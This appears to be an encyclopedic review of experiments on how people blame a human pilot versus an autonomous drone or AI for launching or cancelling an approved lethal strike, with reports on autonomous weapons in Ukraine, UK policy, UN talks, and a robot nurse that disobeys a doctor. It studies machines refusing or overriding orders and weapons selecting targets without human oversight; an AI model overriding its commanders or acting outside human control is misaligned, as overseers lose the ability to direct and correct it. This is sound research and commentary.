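# Blame for Obeying or Refusing a Lethal Order: Human Pilots and AI Compared

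## The strike dilemma and the questions it raises

The strike dilemma is a test case from moral psychology about lethal force. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, and then a child walks into the blast zone. Launching the missile would stop the bombing but put the child's life at risk, and cancelling the strike would let the bombers go ahead. In one version a human drone pilot decides whether to launch; in others an autonomous drone decides, or an artificial intelligence (AI) program with no body. Each reader judges the decision in only one version, so differences in the answers point to differences in how people see a pilot and a machine.

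The plot comes from *Eye in the Sky*, a 2016 film by Gavin Hood. A secret drone operation sets out to capture some terrorists, but the aim changes to killing them when the military discovers that they are planning a suicide attack. Just as the command to fire goes out, the pilot notices the child and vetoes the launch, and an international dispute follows over whether to wait. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz turned this into a vignette experiment, in which people read randomly assigned versions of a short story and judge the person or machine in it. (A longer book chapter with the same title came out in 2019.) Their main change was to give the decision to one agent, which they admit departs somewhat from how a real military works. The commanders in the story have already given their approval, and the pilot, drone or AI makes the final decision.

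### Wrongness, blame and refusal

Malle and colleagues asked each participant whether the decision was morally wrong, yes or no, and then how much blame the agent deserved for it, from 0 to 100. A participant may think that firing was wrong and still put little blame on a pilot whose superiors told him to fire. The order is then a justification, meaning a reason that makes the agent's act more acceptable and so lowers the blame.

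Older dilemma experiments mostly asked whether a possible action would be acceptable. Scheutz and Malle point out that this question brings out the norms people hold, while blame concerns a particular agent who has already acted. People can therefore hold a pilot and a machine to the same norm but blame them unequally for the same choice, which is roughly what the strike dilemma experiments found. Here, "blame asymmetry" means that the decision to launch or cancel the strike changes blame for a human differently than it does for a machine.

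The pilot is part of a command structure, the hierarchy of people who may give, approve or withdraw an order. She obeys if she carries the order out, and refuses if she declines but leaves those in command free to act otherwise. For example, she has refused if she says over the radio that she will not fire and her commander can then give the job to another crew. Quietly ruining the missile's guidance system is not refusal in this sense, because it takes the decision away from everyone above her. The difference matters much more when the agent is a machine, because asking for a machine that can decline an order is asking for much less than a machine that can override its commanders.

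These words may not fit the strike dilemma exactly, because the commanders in the experiment have *approved* the strike, and approval need not be an order. On one reading, someone with clearance to fire may decide not to use it. Malle and colleagues use both descriptions, writing of an "approved" decision and also of a pilot who was following orders. They also wrote a version in which the pilot checks in with the commanders and is explicitly given full authority to decide. In the standard version, the reader has to guess how much discretion the pilot has.

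In this story, launching is also the obedient choice, the active choice, and the choice most participants preferred. Participants who blame someone for cancelling could therefore be objecting to the disobedience, the inaction, or the bombing that follows. A single pair of stories about one missile cannot separate these explanations.

### Deadly, unethical and unlawful orders

People who argue about whether soldiers or machines should refuse orders often have quite different orders in mind.

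The law of war does not forbid every order that will foreseeably kill civilians. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The second requirement, proportionality, forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects. The expected death of one civilian does not by itself make an attack disproportionate.

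A survey can establish whether most people think an order is unethical, but not whether it is unlawful, which depends on legal rules rather than public opinion. Lawyers call an unlawful order "manifestly unlawful" when it is so plainly illegal that a subordinate has no excuse for obeying it. Public opinion and the law can differ in both directions. Many people would balk at an order to bomb retreating soldiers who have not surrendered, though the law generally permits it. Many might approve of an order to shoot captured bombers, though it would be a war crime.

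A foreseeable risk to a civilian is the only thing the strike dilemma shares with the orders people usually have in mind when they praise refusal. Legal commanders have cleared the strike, and between 80 and 83 percent of participants, depending on the agent, said it should go ahead. So a pilot who cancels it resists a decision that most participants support and that nothing in the story marks as illegal. It would be a mistake to expect the same blame for a soldier who refuses to fire on prisoners.

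### Three questions

The case raises three questions, and an answer to one of them does not carry over to the others.

Experiments can show whom people blame, at least for the participants and scenarios the experimenters chose. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) justify such experiments by calling ordinary people the likely arbiters of whether a machine's life-and-death decisions are morally acceptable. That seems right as a prediction about politics, at least in democracies, but it does not make the public's judgments correct.

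Who deserves blame? The candidates include the pilot, the commanders who approved the strike, the operators who switched a machine on and the company that built it. It may also be that nobody does. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes a wrong and no human seems fairly to blame. Law and moral argument have to settle the question, and a blame rating of 60 out of 100 is at best a clue to the answer.

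What a machine should be built to do is a separate question from whether it deserves blame. Even if everyone agreed that an AI deserves blame for cancelling the strike, an engineer might still build one that cancels whenever a child appears, because its cameras are poor or because a mistaken launch cannot be undone. An engineer could also build an AI that launches even if everyone agreed that it deserves blame for launching.

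### How near the case is to practice

Weapons that pick their own targets exist and, according to the best public evidence, have killed people. The phrase "autonomous weapon" tends to obscure the difference between these and weapons that would consider whether to carry out an order.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anews notes that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The definition excludes drones that a remote pilot steers and aims, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Watts adds in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British parliament, that people specify the weapon's target profiles beforehand and set limits on its strikes.

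The British government has used a much stricter definition, quoted in Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, under which an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can decide on a course of action without human oversight. Enemark observes that this seems to cover only some highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. The AI in the strike dilemma would meet this definition because it understands the purpose of the approved plan it has received and can weigh the child's life against the bombing. The weapons now in use in Ukraine meet at most the broader definition.

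Few autonomous attacks have been reported, and the details are rather unclear. In 2021 a United Nations panel described Turkish-made drones in Libya that could attack without a data link to an operator. According to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021), the panel's report left unclear whether they had killed anyone. The next case became public in June 2026, when the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test that Ukrainian forces had run two years earlier near Bakhmut. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* gives the fullest account. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, with instructions to destroy whatever their recognition software found in a set area. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones went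 in afterwards, and the testers concluded from what these showed that the attack had killed a few soldiers and destroyed one truck.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, no recording of the attack exists, and the story comes from Kokhanovskyy, who works in the drone industry and told it at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy had organised. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) sensibly includes the caveat "if confirmed". Kokhanovskyy also said that Ukraine had not used the technology on a large scale because its defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He added that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to loosen the rule.

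The evidence is better for a strike on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians, among them a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* relays the findings of a New York Times investigation. Russian operators sent a small fixed-wing drone, a Molniya, towards a petrol station. Onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then picked the final aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. On recovered computer modules, investigators found unencrypted code that listed the classes of object to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drones had no antennas for remote control.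 The investigators were from Ukraine, a party to the war, but the chip maker Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

The software selected a propane tank, but the aircraft hit a building. It did not choose these three people or accept their deaths in order to hit the tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) similarly writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the human operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and he takes this as a reason to doubt that laws built around individual intent can reach such deaths. But the operators did choose to send an explosive drone at a petrol station in a city, and they can bear a good deal of responsibility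 for that choice without any theory of machine agency.

Nothing in these reports resembles the deliberation in the strike dilemma either. Recognition software sorts what a camera sees into categories. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, which follows the New York Times closely, gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have begun to prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition. A drone of this sort may well fail to attack because the sheeting worked or because it found no match, but this is not a refusal, since the drone has no representation of an order or of a reason to decline it.

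Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* suggests that recent advances may make it possible to train weapons to act with a "moral compass", with humans still overseeing them, but no public evidence shows that any weapon now in service can make moral judgments. Anews notes that the public record does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack, so a strike that looks autonomous may have involved a person, and the reverse may also be true.

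Governments, meanwhile, are debating whether machines should select targets without human involvement. British policy since 2022 has called for human involvement appropriate to the context when forces select and attack targets. In late May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times, in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, that Britain must be able to dispense with human involvement if necessary, because "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. According to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the interview, he denied that this contradicted official policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports similar debates in other NATO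 countries and an American push for fully autonomous weapons. Critics have concentrated on the consequences for civilians. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, objects among other things that the British defence ministry fails to record civilian harm. Carns was discussing machines that choose targets when no person does, which is a separate project from building a machine that can refuse a target a person has chosen.

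States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Under the compromise described in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Meanwhile, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to any other.

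## Experiments with a pilot, a drone and an AI

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used the strike dilemma in three online experiments with a total of 1,825 participants. The 2019 chapter by Malle and colleagues covers the same three experiments as the 2017 paper, so the two publications are a single body of evidence.

Study 1 had 720 participants. Malle and colleagues combined three agents (the human pilot, the autonomous drone and the AI) with two decisions (launching the missile and cancelling the strike) to make six versions of the story. Each participant read one version, chosen at random, so the groups should have been alike in age, politics and attitudes to war.

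Many participants did not accept that a machine can be a moral agent. In Study 1, 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone took this view. Malle and colleagues excluded these participants before comparing the agents. The figures for the whole paper are similar, with 72 percent of respondents comfortable making moral judgments about the AI and 51 percent about the drone.

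The difference between the drone and the AI is odd because both have the same job in the story and face the same choice. Gall and Stanton's *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) repeats a suggestion that a drone makes people think of a passive metal device, while an AI better fits their idea of an agent that can earn praise and blame. If so, whether the public blames a weapon may depend partly on what its maker calls it.

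### Wrongness and blame in the first two studies

Among the remaining participants, 26 percent of those who read that the pilot cancelled the strike called this morally wrong, compared with 15 percent of those who read that she launched it. The pattern was reversed for the machines, with 20 percent calling it wrong to cancel and 28 percent calling it wrong to launch.

These are all minorities. Even for the pilot who cancelled, about three quarters of those who judged her thought she did nothing morally wrong, so Study 1 does not show that the public condemns pilots who hold their fire.

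Other researchers usually cite these studies for their result on blame. Malle and colleagues report an interaction between agent and decision of 7.2 points each way on the 100-point blame scale, with an effect size of d = 0.22.

An interaction is a difference between differences. Take the average blame an agent got for cancelling, subtract the average blame it got for launching, and call the result the agent's gap. If the pilot and the machines had equal gaps, there would be no interaction, even if people blamed the pilot twenty points more than the machines whatever she did. The blame asymmetry is the difference between the gaps:

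$$\text{asymmetry} = (P_{\text{cancel}} - P_{\text{launch}}) - (M_{\text{cancel}} - M_{\text{launch}})$$

Here *P* stands for the pilot's average blame and *M* for the machines'. Researchers often report an interaction after removing the "main effects", which are the overall differences between the agents and between the decisions. In Study 1 this leaves a gap of +7.2 for the pilot and −7.2 for the machines, so the asymmetry is 7.2 − (−7.2), or 14.4 points.

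The figure of −7.2 is the machines' gap after removing the main effect of the decision, which means subtracting the average of the two gaps, *A*, from each of them. Adding *A* back gives the gaps in the ratings people actually gave, which are *A* + 7.2 for the pilot and *A* − 7.2 for the machines. People therefore blamed the machines less for cancelling than for launching only if *A* was below 7.2, and the −7.2 alone doesn't show whether it was.

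The pilot's gap was probably well above that. Malle and colleagues put the raw gap at more than 20 points in the standard story. Study 2, which had 549 participants, gave a slightly larger interaction of 9.6 points each way (d = 0.26). The table shows the arithmetic for both studies, and the last two rows use an assumed gap of exactly 20 points for the pilot.

| Blame for cancelling minus blame for launching | Study 1 | Study 2 |
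|---|---|---|
| Pilot, main effects removed | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Machines, main effects removed | −7.2 | −9.6 |
| Asymmetry (pilot minus machines) | 14.4 | 19.2 |
| Average gap *A*, if the pilot's raw gap was 20 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| Machines' raw gap, on the same assumption | +5.6 | +0.8 |

In these figures, the machines got slightly more blame for cancelling than for launching, or about the same for both. This agrees with Gall and Stanton's description of the 2019 chapter. They report that the pilot got far more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the artificial agents got similar blame for both.

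The asymmetry also doesn't show whether people blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling, less than the machines for launching, or both. A pilot therefore can't learn from the interaction whether people would blame her more than a machine for cancelling.

The effect sizes are small by the usual conventions in psychology. The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. A difference of 7.2 points with a *d* of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 33 points, and a difference of 9.6 with a *d* of 0.26 implies about 37. Participants who read the same story therefore disagreed by much more than the average differences in the table. The asymmetry is detectable in a sample of several hundred people, but it would barely help predict how harshly a particular juror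 or fellow officer would judge a particular pilot.

### Did the exclusions create the asymmetry?

Random assignment made the groups in Study 1 alike, but the analysis then left out about half of the participants who read about the drone and more than a quarter of those who read about the AI. There was no comparable reason to leave out those who read about the pilot. Those who remained in the drone group were willing to treat a drone as a moral agent. They may have liked technology more than the average participant, or been more inclined to assign blame in general, and either trait could affect their ratings.

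Malle and colleagues respond by limiting their claims to participants who were willing to judge a machine; those are the people they say applied the same norms to humans and machines. There is a decent argument for leaving the others out. Someone who thinks that blaming a drone is a category mistake will probably enter zero whatever the drone does, so the zero is not a judgment about whether the drone chose well.

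If the objectors had stayed in and all entered zero for both decisions, the drone's two average blame ratings would have been even closer together. With the pilot's gap unchanged, the asymmetry would have been about as large or slightly larger. So the asymmetry probably did not arise simply from leaving out their zeros.

Excluding the objectors may also have caused a subtler bias, which is harder to rule out. Nobody knows how they would have judged a machine they took seriously, or whether the half of the people reading about the pilot who would have objected to a drone judged him differently from the other half. An experimenter could find out by asking all participants about their attitude to machines before they read any story, and then making the same exclusions in every group.

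### A theory of blame

Malle had worked on blame for years before the strike studies, and the explanation he and his colleagues offer for the asymmetry comes from that work. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) called their account a step model, because each judgment builds on an earlier one. The fullest statement is by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, and later writers call it the path model. A person who is deciding whether to blame someone goes through these steps:

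1. **Norm.** The person notices an event that violates a norm. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, treats a response to some such violation as part of what a moral judgment is.
2. **Cause.** Did an agent bring the event about? If lightning started the fire, nobody is to blame for it and the later questions never come up.
3. **Intention.** Did the agent act intentionally? What the person asks next depends on the answer.
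4. **Reasons**, if the act was intentional. What were the agent's reasons, and did they justify the act? Blame is minimal if they did and maximal if they did not, with degrees in between.
5. **Preventability**, if the event was unintentional. Should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so? Malle and his co-authors call these questions obligation and capacity.

The fifth step applies to the Russian drone that hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia. As far as is known, nobody meant it to hit the building, so the question is who had both the duty and the ability to prevent the crash. The strike dilemma mostly belongs to the fourth step, since launching and cancelling are both intentional. Blame should then depend on whether the agent had good enough reasons.

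However, the pilot who launches does not intend the child's death, so a reader who focuses on the death may go to the fifth step instead. The questions there are easy to answer. She could have prevented the death by not firing, and whether she should have depends on the same reasons as before.

Other psychologists have questioned the order of the steps. In reply to the theory, Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* suggests that blame may be a dynamic process that runs in both directions and repeats, with people's thoughts about what might have happened influencing their judgments of cause. Suppose a participant in a strike study first feels that the pilot did badly and then looks for a reason. "She disobeyed" is easy to find, and the participant will offer it sincerely even though it did not produce the feeling. Participants' explanations of their ratings are therefore weaker evidence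 about the causes of blame than they appear to be.

Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, describe their research as being about possible exceptions to standard models of blame. People sometimes blame a person whom someone else has wronged, and it is hard to see which norm the victim is supposed to have violated. The strike dilemma fits these models better because the agent chooses, and each choice violates a norm that most people hold.

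A different limitation is that the strike studies measure private judgments of blame. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* (2022), which defends the theory, argues that blaming someone is also a social act with bad consequences for the person who blames, so communities expect that person to have evidence and to produce it. A participant who moves a slider in an anonymous survey faces no such consequences and answers to nobody. An officer who accuses a pilot in front of her squadron does face them, and might well be more careful or might keep quiet.

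### Different norms or different justifications

On this theory, judgments of a pilot and a machine could differ in two obvious places. People might apply different norms to them at the first step, or grant them different justifications at the fourth.

When Malle and colleagues asked what the agent *should* do, support for launching was about equally high for all three agents. This counts against a natural explanation of the differences in blame, that people apply different norms to machines. Many people might want a machine to carry out the approved plan and leave the agonising to humans, and others might hold that a machine must never endanger a child, whatever a human may do. If people held machines to a different standard, it should have appeared in these answers.

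This is good evidence against a large difference in norms, but someone who thinks the pilot is strictly obliged to launch would give the same answer as someone who thinks launching is only slightly better. A participant could also want both agents to launch for different reasons. The machine should launch because that saves more lives, and the pilot should launch for that reason and also because a soldier has a duty to carry out the mission. A duty to obey is itself a norm, and it applies more readily to a soldier than to a program. So participants who say that both agents should launch may still hold them to different norms, and that difference could affect blame.

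Malle and colleagues prefer the explanation in terms of justifications. They argue that people readily see a human pilot as part of a command structure, but less readily see a machine that way. When the pilot launches the strike, her superiors' approval lowers her blame. When she cancels it, she loses this justification and also goes against her superiors' plan, which can raise her blame. If people think of the machine as outside the hierarchy, approval should not affect its blame, which should be about the same for both decisions. The raw ratings appear to show this pattern.

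The argument explains why the pilot's ratings change while the machines' ratings stay the same. But much of the evidence for it in the first two studies is indirect. The authors are suitably cautious, writing that the differences in blame "seem to stem from" different assumptions about where agents stand in social structures.

Malle and Scheutz gave a somewhat different explanation in a 2021 review of this research and other work on life-and-death decisions. They argued that people grant a human certain justifications because they can imagine what the situation is like for a human, but do not grant a machine the same justifications because they cannot imagine its experience.

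The two explanations are compatible, since imagining a pilot's situation includes imagining her superiors, but they lead to different predictions. Imagining her situation should reduce blame for cancelling at least as much as for launching, because most people can easily picture seeing a child in the blast zone and being unable to fire. Yet the pilot got more blame for cancelling, which the command structure explains better than sympathy does. Sympathy should also reduce blame for humans outside the military, but an early draft by Malle and Scheutz, about a runaway mine train, reports no human-robot difference in blame among 199 participants.

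### Changing the pilot's authority

In Study 3, with 556 participants, Malle and colleagues tried to test the command-structure explanation more directly by varying how autonomous the drone was and how much authority the pilot had. If the command structure produces the asymmetry, a pilot whose commanders have left the decision to her should be judged more like the machines, because she disobeys no one by cancelling and can't cite an order to justify launching. A machine that participants see as subordinate to the commanders should likewise be judged more like the standard pilot.

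As expected, the raw gap between the pilot's ratings for cancelling and launching shrank, from over 20 points in the standard story to 8.5 points when the commanders had explicitly given her full authority to decide. That is not far from the machines' gap in the table above.

The statistical support for the explanation is weak. The results that mattered most to it had p-values of .24 and .07, above the usual threshold of .05. Chance alone would produce results at least this strong about one time in four and one time in fourteen, respectively.

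A study of this size would be likely to produce weak results like these even if the command-structure explanation were true. If ratings varied as much as in Study 1, with a standard deviation of 33, and about 90 people read each version of the story, the standard error of a difference between two gaps would be 33 × √(4/90), or about 7 points. A 12-point drop in the pilot's gap would then be less than two standard errors and would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 had too few participants to confirm or refute the explanation.

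The gap may shrink because people blame an authorised pilot less for cancelling, now that cancelling is no longer disobedience, or because they blame her more for launching, now that the decision is entirely hers. Only the first explanation would show that people had been blaming the pilot for refusing, while the second would show that the approval had been protecting her from blame when she fired. Both fit the command-structure explanation, but the difference would matter a lot to an air force that wanted its pilots to feel free to refuse.

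The vagueness of the standard story makes this worse, because the average rating combines readers who take the commanders' approval as an order with readers who take it as permission. A plain order ("fire now") might therefore produce a larger asymmetry than in Studies 1 and 2. A third version of the pilot's story with such an order could test this, alongside the standard version and the one with full authority.

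No independent research group appears to have published a direct replication of the strike studies. Studies 2 and 3 repeat parts of Study 1, which makes it less likely that the results were due to chance but does less to rule out problems with anything all three share, such as the basic plot and the exclusions. Later research on military AI has mostly asked other questions. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public, a better sample than the strike studies had. But the experiments measured how much people blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. That is a case of preventability in Malle's theory, and little can be inferred from it about an agent who knowingly chooses between a child and a bombing.

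### A strike that most people wanted

The studies' biggest limitation on refusal is that they don't measure blame for refusing an order that people think unethical, because most participants favoured the strike.

Malle's theory suggests how blame could differ in that case. If a participant thinks an order is wrong, a pilot who refuses it has violated at most the norm of obedience, and with strong justification. The participant might not blame her at all. The interesting comparison would then be between a pilot and a machine that both *obey*. Participants might blame the pilot less because she was under orders but make no such allowance for the machine, and so blame the machine more for obeying. This is only a prediction, which the strike studies can't confirm.

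Looking only at the minority who opposed the strike would not help much either. Fewer than one in five did, or about 100 of the 549 participants. Splitting them between the pilot and the machines, and between launching and cancelling, would leave about 25 in each group before any exclusions. Because the ratings vary so widely, the standard error of the asymmetry would be about 13 points, nearly as large as the asymmetry in Study 1.

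Perhaps so many people wanted the strike because people discount bystanders in war. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five studies, with 2,204 participants in total, on a similar dilemma. An American pilot in Iraq has followed a known Islamic State (ISIS) chemical weapons maker to a farmhouse. A second person is inside. The pilot can fire and kill both, or refuse and let both live.

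In the first version, with 464 Americans in 2016, the researchers varied who the second person was. The share of participants who said that the pilot should fire was 77.9 percent when the person was another ISIS soldier, 58.5 percent when the story gave no information about the person, and 24.2 percent when the person was an innocent civilian farmer. Participants even rated the unknown person as more deserving of death than a farmer who was making money from the war.

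Danielson and his co-authors conclude that people tend to assume an unidentified bystander is an enemy. In a follow-up with 93 Americans, 61 percent said they thought the bystander belonged to ISIS. Those who wanted the pilot to fire put the likelihood that he did at 71 percent on average, compared with 46 percent among those who did not. The researchers acknowledge that people may favour firing because they think the bystander is an enemy, or may persuade themselves he is an enemy because they favour firing. When the researchers told another group of participants the exact probability that he belonged to ISIS, support for firing rose with that probability. This suggests that beliefs about the bystander do affect support for firing, though the reverse may also be true.

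Participants assumed the bystander was guilty less consistently than they supported the bombing. In a later American sample, only about half of participants said the bystander was a combatant, although the average estimate of that probability was still slightly above 50 percent. In a British sample, 37 percent said so, and only 32.5 percent wanted the pilot to fire on an unidentified bystander.

This bias can't be the main reason for the support in the strike dilemma, because the bystander there is a child and no one has to guess whether the child is a terrorist. The nearest match in the farmhouse story is the innocent farmer. Fewer than a quarter of Americans wanted to fire on him, while more than four fifths wanted the strike to go ahead in the strike dilemma.

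The two stories differ in other ways that might account for this. Firing on the farmhouse is certain to kill the farmer, while the strike puts the child at risk. The ISIS member makes weapons that someone may use some day, while the terrorists in the compound are preparing an attack. In the 2020 repeat of the farmhouse study, 57 percent of those who wanted the pilot to fire appealed to the greater good, typically the many people whom chemical weapons might kill. The text of the strike dilemma nearly states this argument outright. Of those who opposed firing on the farmhouse, 70 percent appealed to the bystander's innocence. The child's innocence apparently carried less weight against an imminent bombing.

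The commanders' approval may also have raised support for the launch. A reader who learns that the responsible people have examined and cleared a strike has some reason to think it is justified, apart from any duty to obey. If the approval did raise support, the 80 percent who wanted the launch were partly deferring to the same command structure that is supposed to explain the blame ratings. They seem to have done so even when the agent was a machine, since their answers about what the agent should do hardly differed between agents. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that people see machines as outside the hierarchy.

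People can also want a strike and still feel quite uneasy about it. In the farmhouse studies, participants who chose to fire were consistently less comfortable with their choice than those who chose not to. Danielson and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "In war, everything and anything is fair game". Those who agreed more strongly were more willing to bomb an innocent bystander, but no more likely to think that the bystander deserved to die. If participants in the strike studies felt similarly torn, that would help explain why so many wanted the pilot to launch and so few thought it morally wrong when she cancelled.

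It is hard to say how far the support extends beyond these samples. American and British participants in the farmhouse studies differed widely, and the researchers link this to American support for "total war", in which civilians count as legitimate targets. They also found some sign that people with military ties are more willing to fire on an unidentified bystander. Pilots and the officers who would judge them might therefore answer differently from the online volunteers in the strike studies.

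The farmhouse story would be a good basis for the missing experiment. Roughly three quarters of Americans oppose firing when the innocent farmer is inside. An experimenter could add a commander who clearly orders either a pilot or an AI to fire, and have the agent obey or refuse. This would separate blame for refusing from blame for letting a popular strike fail.

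## Experiments outside war that test rival explanations

A set of experiments using a hospital story comes fairly close to this design, although the order is not lethal. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient in 2035 who refuses medication. The nurse is either a human or an advanced robot. The supervising doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes the medication, because the patient might otherwise be in danger, but the nurse has reason to think it is not strictly necessary. In one ending the nurse medicates the patient by force, and in the other the nurse disobeys the doctor and respects the patient's wishes.

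The hospital case differs from the strike dilemma in that many people find the ordered act morally objectionable in itself. A nurse who refuses spares the patient that act.

### Obeying and refusing in the hospital

Participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, such as whether it was "morally right" or "inhumane". The ratings formed an approval score from 1 to 7, not a blame rating. The abstract gives 2,150 participants, but the four experiments in the main text total 2,103 people recruited and 1,883 analysed.

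In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library approved of the robot nurse about one point less than the human nurse when the nurse used force. When the nurse refused, they approved of both equally.

The published test statistics also show roughly how much approval each nurse lost by obeying. An *F* statistic compares the size of a difference with the noise in the data. If the groups are of about equal size, its square root is proportional to the difference, so that

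$$\frac{\text{human's loss}}{\text{robot's loss}} = \frac{\sqrt{F_{\text{choice}}}-\sqrt{F_{\text{interaction}}}}{\sqrt{F_{\text{choice}}}+\sqrt{F_{\text{interaction}}}}$$

The ratio is 0.16 in the first experiment (from values of 9.51 and 4.93) and 0.16, 0.27 and 0.29 in the other three. Obeying the doctor therefore lowered approval a lot for the robot but only a little for the human nurse, so the preference for refusal in these studies applies mostly to robots.

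Laakasuo and colleagues then varied the story to see whether the robot's penalty for using force would go away:

- **Competence** (981 participants). The nurse was either precise and admired by colleagues or prone to constant mistakes. The robot's penalty was 0.58 points if it was competent and 0.68 if it was not.
- **Outcome** (267 participants). The patient was either unchanged the next day or dead from a sudden illness. A death lowered approval of whatever the nurse had done, but the robot's penalty remained, at 0.56 points if the patient lived and 0.70 if the patient died.
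- **Chain of command** (500 participants). The supervising doctor was either a human or an AI. The robot's penalty appeared in both cases. Participants thought better of refusal when the order came from an AI, and a robot that refused an AI doctor got the most approval of any nurse who refused.

In the competence experiment, participants also approved more of a competent human nurse who disobeyed the doctor than of one who obeyed, but this preference reversed when the nurse was incompetent. It did not reverse for the robot. People seem to think that a human who makes mistakes should defer to the doctor, but they do not apply this rule to a robot.

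These results fit the command-structure explanation fairly well, since it predicts that people will judge a machine more harshly than a human for carrying out an objectionable order. Laakasuo and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of what Malle and colleagues found, because people in the strike studies expected humans to follow the chain of command. But both results can have the same cause if an order affects judgments of humans but not of machines. In the strike dilemma, the commanders approve the launch and most people favour it, which should widen the gap between the pilot's ratings for launching and for refusing. In the hospital, the order is to use force, but most people morally favour refusal. These opposing influences keep the human nurse's two ratings close together, while the robot's ratings depend only on what people think of force.

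The nursing studies can't confirm this, because every version of the story contains an order. A version in which the nurse decides alone would test whether the human's advantage in using force disappears. The chain-of-command experiment also counts somewhat against the explanation. If machines stand outside the hierarchy, a robot's rating should not depend on who gave the order. Yet switching to an AI doctor affected judgments of the robot and the human by about the same amount.

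Interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, suggest another reason for the robot's penalty: some residents thought a human nurse, unlike a robot, could question an order even while carrying it out. The residents heard only the version in which a robot uses force, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot about the robot. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some found that worse because a human would know what she was doing. Others found it better because a human could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

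### Inaction and different norms

Blame for cancelling the strike might really be blame for inaction. The trolley problem, a standard puzzle in moral philosophy, can help test this explanation because it involves no order. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one.

Malle and colleagues published a version with a human or a robot decision-maker in 2015. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. People blamed the human more for sacrificing the one than for doing nothing, and blamed the robot about equally for either choice. Their judgments of wrongness differed more sharply. They thought it more wrong for the human to act and more wrong for the robot not to. Komatsu and colleagues found in 2021 that both Japanese and American participants judged a robot more harshly than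 a human specifically for doing nothing. They suggested that a human's inaction is easier to understand. People may easily imagine a person freezing, but wonder why anyone gave the job to a robot that does nothing.

Later accounts of the 2015 experiment disagree on whether people blamed the robot more overall. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports that they tended to, while Sundvall and colleagues report that they did not. The accounts agree on how blame varied with the choice.

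In the strike dilemma, the drone and the AI received relatively less blame than the pilot for cancelling. They should have received relatively more if people were generally hard on machines that fail to act. The robot nurse also received no extra blame for leaving a patient unmedicated. Inaction may well matter in the trolley problem, but it can't explain the asymmetry in the strike and nurse cases.

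The idea that people apply different norms to humans and machines explains the trolley-problem results better than those of the strike studies, where people wanted much the same from a pilot and a machine. In the trolley problem, people thought different choices were wrong for a human and a robot, which looks like a real difference in norms. People may apply different norms to machines in some situations but not in others.

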